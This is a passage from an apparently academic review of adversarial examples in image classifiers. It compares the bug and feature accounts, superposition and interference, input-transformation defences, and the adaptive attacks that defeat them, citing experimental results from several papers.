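Crawford and colleagues turned Nakkiran's idea into a measurement that works on any adversarial example. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average their outputs. They then measure the Jensen–Shannon distance between the average output for the original image and the average output for the adversarial one. This distance is zero when two lists of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

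A raw distance would be misleading, because confident networks produce larger distances than cautious ones for the same kind of difference. They therefore divide it by a typical distance between the two classes concerned:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x_{src}),\ \tilde f(x_{adv})\right)}{\rho}$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the average output of the four networks, $x_{src}$ the original image and $x_{adv}$ the adversarial one. The denominator $\rho$ is the average distance between the outputs for two unaltered images, one from the original class and one from the target class. Suppose the outputs for unaltered cat and dog pictures are 0.8 apart on average. If an attack on a cat picture moves the four networks' output by 0.72, the score is 0.9, and the networks respond almost as if the picture showed a different animal. If it moves the output by 0.04, the score is 0.05, and the attack has exploited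 something peculiar to the network it was aimed at.

The score depends on the assumption that networks that differ only in their starting weights end up with very similar decision boundaries, because they learn the same patterns from the data. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and expect it to fail for datasets or architectures where results vary a lot between training runs. Even when the assumption roughly holds, the score could mislead. The networks share a design and a training method as well as their data, so a flaw that comes from the design would transfer among them and look like a feature. A real pattern that only the attacked network happened to learn would also be misclassified, as a bug.

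The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.10, for ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 in four ways. (Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights.)

| Budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Standard training on the robust dataset | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
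| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% |

For the standard network, most of the smallest successful perturbations are bugs, but almost none are at the usual budget of 8/255. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013, when their smallest perturbations hardly transferred but enlarged ones did. Crawford and colleagues infer that a bug often needs a smaller change than a feature does, and that a gradient attack tends to find features once the budget allows them. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran found them in 98.6% of his attempts, so the low share reflects which perturbations the attack finds.

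The high shares of bugs under adversarial training are shares of successful attacks, and few attacks succeeded. At 5/255 the attack lowered that network's accuracy from 87.8% to 78.8%, so bugs accounted for about 4 in 100 test images. The standard network lost about 90 points at 3/255, and bugs accounted for about 36 in 100. Adversarial training therefore protects against both bugs and features, and an attacker needs a budget of about 32/255 for features to dominate as much as they do in the standard network at 8/255.

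Crawford and colleagues caution that bugs and features probably form a continuum, and that even an attack designed to find pure bugs may include some features. The cut-off of 0.10 is therefore just a convenient place to divide them. A perturbation with a high score may also fool the attacked network partly through a bug and partly through the shared pattern.

### What a small transformation recovers

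Crawford and colleagues also tested whether features, unlike bugs, survive the augmentations used in training. They used targeted attacks at 16/255, twice the usual budget, to make one set of adversarial examples in the ordinary way and a second set with Nakkiran's loss. Then they applied the training augmentations (random horizontal flips, crops, rotations of up to two degrees and small colour changes) and gave the images back to the same network.

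| Adversarial examples | Target label before | Target label after | True label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 100.0% | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Built not to transfer | 98.1% | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The feature and bug accounts predict these results, and the difference is very large. The attack did not account for the augmentations, so the test covers only static attacks. Even so, a defence that relies on mild shifts and crops will probably recover the correct label for few ordinary adversarial examples at this budget.

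The 85.7% probably overstates somewhat how well the method works. Unlike an ordinary attack, Nakkiran's loss strengthens patterns of the correct class while it fools the attacked network, so the correct label has extra support once the bug is gone. The test also used only one large budget, at which ordinary attacks on this network produce nearly all features. At 1/255, where most successful examples scored as bugs, the same augmentations should restore the correct label far more often, but Crawford and colleagues don't report that test. They suggest using survival under augmentation as a second way to tell bugs from features, but warn that it depends on how strong the training augmentations were.

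### Sharpness and the robust dataset

Small random changes undo bugs so easily that Crawford and colleagues suspected bugs lie in narrow pits of the loss. They plotted the loss around example images in two random directions. Around an adversarial example with a low score the loss rose steeply on all sides, while around one with a high score it was about as flat as around a natural photograph. (One sentence of the paper places bugs in areas of low curvature, but its plots and its later text say the opposite.)

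Sharpness-aware minimisation gave them a way to test whether this sharpness matters. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ that give a low loss. This method looks for weights whose loss stays low when someone perturbs the weights themselves by any $e$ of length less than $r$:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|e\|<r} L(w+e,\, x,\, y)\right]$$

Adversarial training has the same form as sharpness-aware minimisation, except that it perturbs the image instead of the weights. Earlier work found that sharpness-aware minimisation gives some robustness to small attacks without lowering accuracy, and proposed that it teaches networks more robust features.

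The table above suggests a different explanation. At 1/255, sharpness-aware minimisation cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the share at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2% and robust accuracy rose from 47.7% to 64.0%. To test whether the features had also changed, Crawford and colleagues attacked each network by following the gradient of the others, so that the attack could use only shared patterns, and recorded the smallest perturbation that fooled the target network. On CIFAR-10 the average L2 length was 0.38 with both standard training and sharpness-aware minimisation, compared with 1.61 with adversarial training, so sharpness-aware minimisation had removed bugs but left the features as fragile as before.

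This is the nearest thing to a direct test of what fixing bugs would achieve, and the gain is small. At 5/255, the CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 0.7% with or without the method. The result supports Engstrom and colleagues' claim that repairs to the model won't be enough.

Crawford and colleagues also wondered whether bugs could explain why networks trained on the robust dataset are so much less robust than adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues had taken that gap as a sign that robust features alone can't make a network robust. If bugs caused the gap, most successful attacks on such a network should score as bugs. Only 9.6% did at 8/255, which fits the other evidence that these networks still learn fragile patterns.

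### Fragile patterns inside robust ones

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* offered an explanation for this in 2021, arguing that many fragile patterns are small parts of something visible, as the texture of a dog's nose is part of the dog's shape. It calls such patterns entangled with robust ones.

To test this, the paper uses a network trained on relabelled adversarial examples, so the network should have learned only fragile patterns. The test images were rebuilt with the method used to make the robust dataset, so they should contain only robust patterns. If fragile patterns were separate artefacts, the rebuilt images would lack them and the network would do no better than chance.

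On CIFAR-10, a network trained with random targets classified 21% to 23% of the rebuilt images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Leakage could explain the difference. A network trained with a fixed relabelling rule, under which visible features are misleading, scored 11.1% to 14.3%, depending on how robust the source network was. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it scored 21.8% to 24.4%, compared with about 11% for guessing. Visible features should have pushed these scores below chance, so the margin above chance is a lower bound on the effect of entangled patterns.

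The CIFAR-10 margin is small, though, and an adversarially trained network isn't perfectly robust, so some unrelated fragile patterns may have remained after the rebuilding. The ImageNet result is more convincing. If it is right, many non-robust features are more like a cat's fur texture than a trace left by the camera, and so less like shortcuts. It would also be hard to remove them from a dataset without damaging the visible patterns they belong to.

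The paper also found that a slightly robust network is a better source of transferable attacks than an ordinary one. The effect was strongest for targeted attacks, which hardly transferred from the ordinary network in its experiments. The paper suggests that ordinary networks often rely on different fragile parts of the same visible object. A perturbation can then exploit a real pattern that few other networks use, and Crawford and colleagues' score would place it closer to a bug than it is.

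### Superposition and interference

The experiments so far test only whether a network responds to a pattern. Newer work examines how the network stores its features. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, and researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store 100 features if their directions overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, works tolerably well as long as few features are active at once.

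The cost is interference. If the layer's output is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $v_i$ its direction, with length one, then the network reads feature $j$ as

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is the amount that other features add to the reading of feature $j$ because they overlap with it. In a natural image most features are inactive, so the sum is small and the network can learn to ignore it. An attacker can slightly activate many features at once, all in the harmful direction. Suppose feature $j$ overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the attacker can raise any feature by up to 0.05. Raising $j$ directly adds 0.05 to its reading. Raising the other 50 by the same amount adds another 0.25, or 0.005 each. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, with pixels instead of stored features.

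Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a toy model that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. The rarer the features are, the more of them the model represents. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these models with different degrees of feature rarity and attacked each with a perturbation one tenth the length of a typical input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per hidden unit, but dipped where the model stored features in opposite pairs. In such a pair, activating one feature pushes the reading of the other below zero, and the model's output layer turns negative readings into zero.

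Varying how often features appear also changes the data, so this isn't a clean test of superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should work against their result. They also ran the experiment in the other direction and found that adversarial training on fixed data reduced the number of features per unit. The average interference between features was about twice as high in a non-robust toy model as in a robust one. The trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

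The researchers had only indirect measures for real networks, because nobody knows the true list of features in an image classifier. They fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with different adversarial budgets. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is trained to rebuild a layer's output from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary of features. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders rebuilt layer outputs more accurately for more robust networks, as expected if those networks store fewer overlapping features. Projected gradient descent also raised the average number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351.

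Both results fit the account, but they also fit other explanations. Adversarial training may simplify a network's outputs in other ways that make them easier to reconstruct. The autoencoder learned from natural images, so it may use more entries on any unusual input, although the single-step attack raised the number only to 128. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on its robustness.

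Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which the best attack follows from the geometry. The input consists of groups of numbers, one group per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, using weights $W_e$, and then reads off a score for each class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. For an attacker with an L2 budget who wants to move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, the best perturbation is

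$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

Projected gradient descent found perturbations nearly parallel to this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered which group had the largest total.

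Results on the same task suggest that attacks transfer between networks that arrange their classes similarly. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a fixed cycle in which neighbours tended to be active together, networks with different starting weights learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. With an intermediate amount of correlation, 33% transferred.

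The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common alternative to convolutional networks, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predict an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The high figure is partly built in, because the class scores depend only on the narrow layer's output, and with two dimensions an attack has few ways to raise one class without also raising those that point the same way. The narrowest version also classified only 58.7% of images correctly, against 89.3% for the widest. Strong weight decay, which keeps weights small, produced correlations of up to 0.79 without a narrow layer, so the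 effect doesn't depend on that design. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and that other causes may dominate elsewhere.

### Bugs, features or both

Interference involves both features and bugs, although Gorton and Lewis's title presents superposition as an alternative to bugs. The features that the attacker activates are real, and so is the one that the network wrongly detects. The fault is the overlap between them, which comes from how the network stores its features. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the same pattern could be fragile in one network but robust in another that stores it apart from other patterns.

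*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tried to connect the two accounts by planting 30 strong and 70 weak features in the toy model. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak ones at every level of rarity tested, including two levels at which ordinary training dropped none. This agrees with the idea that robust networks have less superposition because they drop non-robust features. But the outcome was close to certain from the start, because a weak feature never exceeded 0.2 and the attack budget works out to roughly 1, so the attacker could erase or invent any weak feature. In a separate run with 100 features of equal strength, adversarial training still dropped more features than ordinary training did, which suggests that crowding can make a feature harmful to keep even when it isn't fragile in the data itself.

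Stevinson and colleagues' formula shows that a single perturbation can combine real evidence with interference. Suppose a network stores seven classes in two dimensions, with their directions evenly spaced, and an attacker wants to move an example to a neighbouring class. Only about 11% of the best attack's effect comes from changing the inputs of the two classes involved, and this part is real evidence about which class has the larger total. The other 89% comes from changing the inputs of the remaining five classes and works only by interference. With seven dimensions and no overlap, the whole effect would come from the two classes involved.

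Most of that perturbation carries no evidence for the target class, yet it would transfer to any network with the same arrangement, so a score based on transfer would count it as a feature. Retraining is a stricter test, because training a new network on such examples, labelled with the target class, would mostly teach it to rely on the wrong inputs, and it should then do badly on unaltered examples. Networks retrained on ordinary CIFAR-10 attacks did well enough under the fixed rule that those attacks must contain more than this kind of interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that retraining works because attacks combine parts of useful mechanisms inside the network, but they didn't test this.

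## Transforming the input before classification

The simplest way to try to recover the correct label is to alter the image before the network classifies it, in the hope of destroying the perturbation while preserving the visible object. Crawford and colleagues found that mild crops and rotations undid most perturbations built to exploit one network's quirks, but hardly any ordinary perturbations. Defenders have therefore tried much stronger alterations, including random combinations of dozens of them.

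### What five transformations do to a small perturbation

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, compared five ways of altering 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs. In the first, cropping and rescaling, they cut 30 random 90-by-90-pixel squares from each photograph, enlarged each square to full size and averaged the network's predictions. Enlarging a crop stretches every pattern in it about two and a half times in each direction and changes its position, so a perturbation computed for particular pixels no longer lines up with the network's filters.

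Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value, here to one of eight levels. JPEG compression splits the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It usually rounds the finest patterns most coarsely, so faint, fine detail tends to round to zero.

The linear example from the first section shows why rounding may not remove the effect of small changes. Eight evenly spaced levels are about 36 brightness levels apart. If an attacker raises a value by eight brightness levels, its rounded version changes only if the value was just below a rounding threshold. That happens for about 22% of values if they are evenly spread, and each of those jumps by the full 36 levels, so the average rise is still eight. With 3,072 inputs and weights of 0.01, the perturbation still moves the total score by about 0.96, as it did without rounding.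 Rounding works better in a flat patch of sky, where all the values may be far enough from a threshold that the whole change disappears.

The other two transformations rebuild the image. Total-variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values in the input $x$ and looks for the smoothest image $z$ that still fits them:

$$\min_z\ \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\, TV(z)$$

Here $M$ is 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for the rest, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $TV(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns of pixels. The constant $\lambda$, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.03, weights the smoothness term. A perturbation that makes neighbouring pixels differ raises $TV$, so the solution smooths most of it away, along with some real texture.

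Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of clean training photographs. For each patch of 5 by 5 pixels, it finds the closest matches among a million clean patches, pastes in one of them and hides the seams. None of the attacker's pixels remain in the result, but the attacker keeps some control over it because those pixels determine which patches match best.

### Recovery when the attacker does not know the transformation

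Guo and colleagues measured a perturbation by its L2 length divided by that of the image. For an image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, a ratio of 0.06 means a typical change of about eight brightness levels. They used four untargeted attacks: the fast gradient sign method, its iterated version, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary is and steps towards it. Carlini–Wagner searches for a small perturbation that changes the network's answer. The attacker had the network's weights but did not know that the image would be transformed before classification.

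An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and the attacks fooled it nearly every time. Averaging over crops recovered the correct label for 40% to 60% of the attacked images, and total-variation minimisation and quilting did so for 30% to 40%. These rates are well above the 4.5% that Crawford and colleagues recovered when they applied mild augmentations to ordinary attacks. Enlarging a small crop changes an image far more than a mild augmentation does, which probably explains part of the difference, but Crawford and colleagues also used targeted attacks and CIFAR-10.

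Quilting and smoothing damage clean images too, so Guo and colleagues trained new networks on transformed photographs. In one test, they gave these networks adversarial images made by attacking the ordinary ResNet-50. In the other, the attacker had access to the new network but left the transformation out of the attack. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50s at a ratio of 0.06.

| Transformation | Network attacked | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Iterated version | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
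|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting | Ordinary | 70.07% | 65.45% | 65.59% | 65.20% | 64.11% |
| Quilting | The defended one | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
| Total variation | The defended one | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Cropping | The defended one | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |

The two quilting rows differ mainly in which network the attacker used. Accuracy under most of the attacks is halved when the attacker uses the network that classifies the quilted images, so much of quilting's apparent success came from attacking a different network. Guo and colleagues' best figure, about 71% under all four attacks, benefits from the same mismatch, and also from the two networks having different architectures.

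Guo and colleagues expected their two strongest methods, smoothing and quilting, to hold up even against an attacker who knew about them, because both make random choices and contain steps with no usable gradient. But they did not test the methods against such an attacker, and left the design of attacks on their defences to future work.

### Averaging over random transformations

A defence that transforms the input at random usually classifies several transformed copies and combines the answers. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, write the general form as

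$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\mathrm{softmax}\, f(t(x;\theta))\right]$$

Here $t(x;\theta)$ is the transformed image, and $\theta$ stands for the random choices, such as the angle of a rotation. The softmax turns the network's scores $f$ into class probabilities. In practice the defender draws a limited number of transformations, averages the probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. Sitawarin and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities worked better than counting one vote per transformed image.

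Adding random noise is the easiest case to analyse. Suppose the defender adds noise $\eta$, with an average of zero, to an image $x$ that already contains a perturbation $\delta$. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w^\top(x + \delta + \eta)\right] = w^\top x + w^\top \delta$$

Averaging the scores of noisy copies cancels the noise but leaves the attacker's shift. In the linear example, the attack moved the score from +0.5 to about −0.46. If the noise has a standard deviation of eight brightness levels, the noisy copies' scores have a standard deviation of 0.017 around −0.46, so practically every copy gets the wrong class. Turning the scores into probabilities before averaging doesn't help, because symmetric noise around a negative score still gives the wrong class the higher average probability.

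Noise can still help a real network when the attacker has found a small region of misclassified inputs, since most noisy copies fall outside it. That matches the sharp loss surfaces around adversarial bugs. Noise can't be expected to help where the output slopes steadily towards the wrong class over a wide area.

Random shifts and crops work differently, because they move the perturbation relative to the weights. Averaging a linear classifier's scores over many shifts gives another linear classifier, whose weights are the average of shifted copies of the old ones. Suppose the new weights each have magnitude 0.006, agree in sign with the old ones at 60% of the pixels, and give a clean image a score of +0.4. The perturbation computed for the old weights then lowers the score by only 0.12, so the label is correct again. An attacker who computes the perturbation for the new weights lowers the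 score by 0.58, which makes the label wrong again. So a transformation can recover the correct label under a static attack without making the combined classifier hard to attack.

### How randomness and non-differentiable steps mislead an attack

A gradient attack chooses how to alter each pixel by calculating how a slight change in its value would affect the loss. Rounding the pixel values makes this gradient zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value. The attack then can't use the gradient to choose a direction, even though a larger step would change the classifier's output.

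A random transformation causes a different problem for the attacker. The attacker computes a gradient for one draw, say a crop from the top left, and gets a perturbation that works for that crop but may fail on the next one the defender draws. Each step of the attack can undo progress from the previous step, so the attack may stall even though perturbations exist that would fool the network on nearly every crop.

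Athalye and colleagues corrected for both problems. Against randomness they used Expectation over Transformation, which averages the gradient over many draws. The method is sound because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

The attacker needs to know the range of possible transformations but not which ones the defender will draw. For steps without a usable gradient, the attack used the simple substitute described in the first section, or another smooth one, but only to compute the gradient. When a substitute was also used to compute the network's answer, the attack became much weaker or failed, depending on the defence.

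Athalye and colleagues attacked the defences of Guo and colleagues. They averaged gradients to attack cropping, used the simple substitute against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and combined both methods against smoothing and quilting. The attack reduced the strongest defence to 0% accuracy and moved every image into a class chosen in advance. The perturbations had a ratio of only 0.01, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered. (The paper gives the root-mean-square change as 0.005 in one place and 0.05 in another. Pixel values don't exceed 1, so only the smaller number fits the ratio.) Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the defence might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works.

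Another defence from the same year, by Xie and colleagues, resized each image at random and padded it with zeros to a fixed size. They tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. They called an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues carried one out by averaging gradients over random draws. This reduced accuracy to 0.0% at an L-infinity budget of about 8/255, even though they counted an image as fooled only if the network misclassified it ten times out of ten.

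These defences were even weaker than that result suggests. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, repeated the attacks using one random transformation per step instead of averaging over several. After the number and size of the steps were adjusted, this simpler attack succeeded on 99.0% of images against the defence of Guo and colleagues, with 1,000 gradient computations, and on 100% against random resizing, with 200. The original attacks had used 30,000. Averaging at each step was unnecessary because taking many small steps, each with a new random transformation, already averages out a modest amount of randomness.

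Averaging over several random draws within each step did help the attack when the defence was more random. Against strong Gaussian noise on ImageNet, targeted attacks succeeded 40.3% of the time with ten draws per step and 34.8% with one, using 1,000 gradient computations in each case.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

In 2019 Raff and colleagues responded by adding more randomness. Their Barrage of Random Transforms picks a set of transformations from a large pool, gives each random settings and applies them in random order. They reported a robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences. Many of the transformations had no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate each one and used the networks' gradients in their attack.

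Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence because its designers could not release their code or trained networks. They compared several ways of estimating the gradient. The attack took 40 steps with a budget of 16/255, which they use throughout for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, only the 21 differentiable ones |
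|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Treat the transformation as changing nothing | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, imitation elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.06% |

More than half of the apparent robustness in the first column came from poor gradients. The imitation networks did worse than the crude assumption that the transformations change nothing. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, but enlarging a crop can move a pixel much further in a 224-pixel-wide image. The attack also has to work backwards through several imitations in a row, so one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

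Even an adaptive attack can therefore be weak. Raff and colleagues included the defence in their attack and approximated gradients with a recognised method, but still greatly overestimated how robust their defence was.

The remaining 25.24% might have reflected a poor choice of transformations, so Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest version they could. They started with 33 transformations, including noise, blur, colour changes, compression, rotation and stylisation. They replaced any that had no gradient with smooth equivalents, and used an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly to apply each one. They then attacked the result with perturbations of up to 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

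| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with averaged gradients | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| Baseline, projected gradient descent with averaged gradients | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| New attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

Every gradient in this experiment was exact, so the difference between 70.79% and 6.34% has nothing to do with non-differentiable steps. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute it to noise in the gradient estimates. In a simplified, convex version of the problem, the attack's remaining error after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to

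$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the gradient varies between draws. When the second term dominates, an attacker needs four times as many steps to halve the error.

The new attack reduces this noise in three ways. First, it averages the network's raw scores across the transformed copies and then maximises the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one, whereas the baseline computes a loss for each copy and averages the losses. Second, it gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which bypass some of the layers. These gradients transfer better between random draws. Third, it combines several running averages of past gradients, so that one unusual draw has less influence. The running averages without the new loss lowered accuracy only to 23%, and the other two changes without any running average left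 it at 51%. Even the full attack needed more than a thousand steps before its progress levelled off.

AutoAttack did worst, although Croce and Hein designed it as a minimum test for new defences. It usually stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it once. With a random defence, that mistake may result from one random draw, and the network may label the image correctly on the next.

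The CIFAR-10 version kept 29.91% accuracy under attack, so random transformations seem to give some protection there. But the defended network was only 81.12% accurate on clean images, compared with 95.10% for the ordinary network. A network with standard adversarial training and no random transformations was 45.30% accurate under attack, and slightly more accurate than the randomised defence on clean images. Training the randomised defence on adversarial examples raised its accuracy under attack to 41.30% on CIFAR-10, but only from 6.34% to 8.68% on Imagenette.

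### The tradeoff between protection and invariance

Gao and colleagues argue that this weakness follows from the design. A classifier $F$ is invariant to a set of transformations if $F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x)$ for every image $x$ and every random choice $\theta$. A perfectly invariant network would give the same answer with or without the transformation, so the defended network would be as easy to fool as the undefended one. Yet defenders try to make their networks as invariant as they can, by training on transformed images and by averaging or voting, because otherwise accuracy on clean images drops.

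They proved that the two aims conflict in a simple model. The input is a single number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The undefended classifier predicts the sign of the number. The defence first adds a random number with a mean of 1, which usually increases the input. Retraining then moves the decision threshold from 0 to 1 to compensate, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining randomness. The table shows the results when the random number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker may change the input by 0.5.

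| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Random shift, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack (third column). By that measure the random shift helps slightly, but the benefit disappears as retraining and voting restore clean accuracy. The last column gives robust accuracy as it is usually defined, over all inputs. The random shift lowers this figure, and retraining and voting only bring it back to where it started, so the defence never improves it in this example. The defence looks more robust in the third column only because it has already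 misclassified some of the inputs that the attacker would otherwise have fooled.

The vote in the last row is also a version of the earlier result about noise. After retraining, the remaining randomness averages to zero, so voting over it reproduces the undefended classifier's predictions, including those on the attacker's inputs.

Experiments on real networks followed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of the Barrage's transformations to Imagenette photographs, with an attack budget of 8/255 and a majority vote over 500 predictions. When they fine-tuned the network on transformed images, its clean accuracy rose above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With strong Gaussian noise, targeted attacks almost never succeeded before fine-tuning and succeeded much more often afterwards. (Noise voting has a separate use, as a way to guarantee that no small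 perturbation changes the answer, and that use does not depend on confusing the attacker.)

The tradeoff may also help explain why the tuned defence of Sitawarin and colleagues collapsed on Imagenette but not on CIFAR-10. The transformations lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points on Imagenette and about 14 on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the CIFAR-10 network was less invariant to them. The comparison is loose, because the Imagenette attacker had twice the budget and far more pixels to change.

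Random transformations can still slow down an attacker who knows little about them and can send only a few queries. Gao and colleagues also suggest that a defence might avoid the tradeoff if its random changes altered the predicted labels of adversarial images but not those of clean images.

### Recovery from the instability of adversarial inputs

Several recent methods test for this difference. They assume that an adversarial image lies just across a decision boundary, so a small disturbance will push it back, while a clean image lies further inside its class.

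The mildest transformation is test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over ordinary flips, crops and colour changes. Crawford and colleagues tested such alterations only against static attacks. Guo and colleagues' crops are a stronger version of test-time augmentation, and Athalye and colleagues defeated them with an adaptive attack that averages gradients.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, used occlusion instead. They slide a small dark square across a CIFAR-10 image and record the network's class probabilities at each position. Their score is the average entropy, a measure of how unsure the network is:

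$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{c} q_s(c)\,\log_2 q_s(c)$$

where $q_s(c)$ is the probability of class $c$ with the square at position $s$, and $N$ is the number of positions. The score is 0 if the network is always certain and about 3.3 if it always rates all ten classes equally likely. An image with a score above a threshold counts as adversarial.

This method detects adversarial images but does not recover their labels. With a 7-by-7-pixel square, it distinguished adversarial images from clean ones with 96% accuracy for JSMA, an attack that changes a few chosen pixels, and 90% for DeepFool. Accuracy was only 76% for projected gradient descent and 62.5% for the closely related BIM, where guessing would give 50%. Li, Xu and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do.

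The pattern makes sense if the method depends on closeness to the boundary. DeepFool stops soon after it crosses the boundary, while projected gradient descent normally keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, so it can end up well inside the wrong class. Li, Xu and colleagues found that images from the iterated gradient attacks had entropies close to those of clean images. They report only standard attacks, not adaptive ones. An adaptive attack would not be hard to design, because the score has a usable gradient and no randomness, so an attacker could search for a perturbation that gives both the wrong class and a low entropy.

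In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) recover labels by attacking the adversarial image a second time. Their method takes an image that a detector has flagged, computes the gradient that makes the network less confident in its current label, and moves the image in that direction until the label changes, which gives the recovered label. The method needs no training and does not use the original image.

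They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with seven untargeted attacks, using 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each combination. It restored the correct label for more than 90% of the examples in every case, and for nearly all of them in many cases. It also worked against attacks that did not use the network's gradients.

The size of the perturbations explains much of this success. The iterated gradient attack on CIFAR-10 changed images by an average L2 length of 0.27, and a second attack of the same kind needed a length of only 0.0008 to reverse the result, so the first had evidently stopped almost exactly at the decision boundary. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is about 1.74, more than six times the length the first attack used. A length of 0.27 changes each pixel value by little more than one brightness level on average. At that size, Crawford and colleagues classed most successful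 perturbations on a standard network as bugs.

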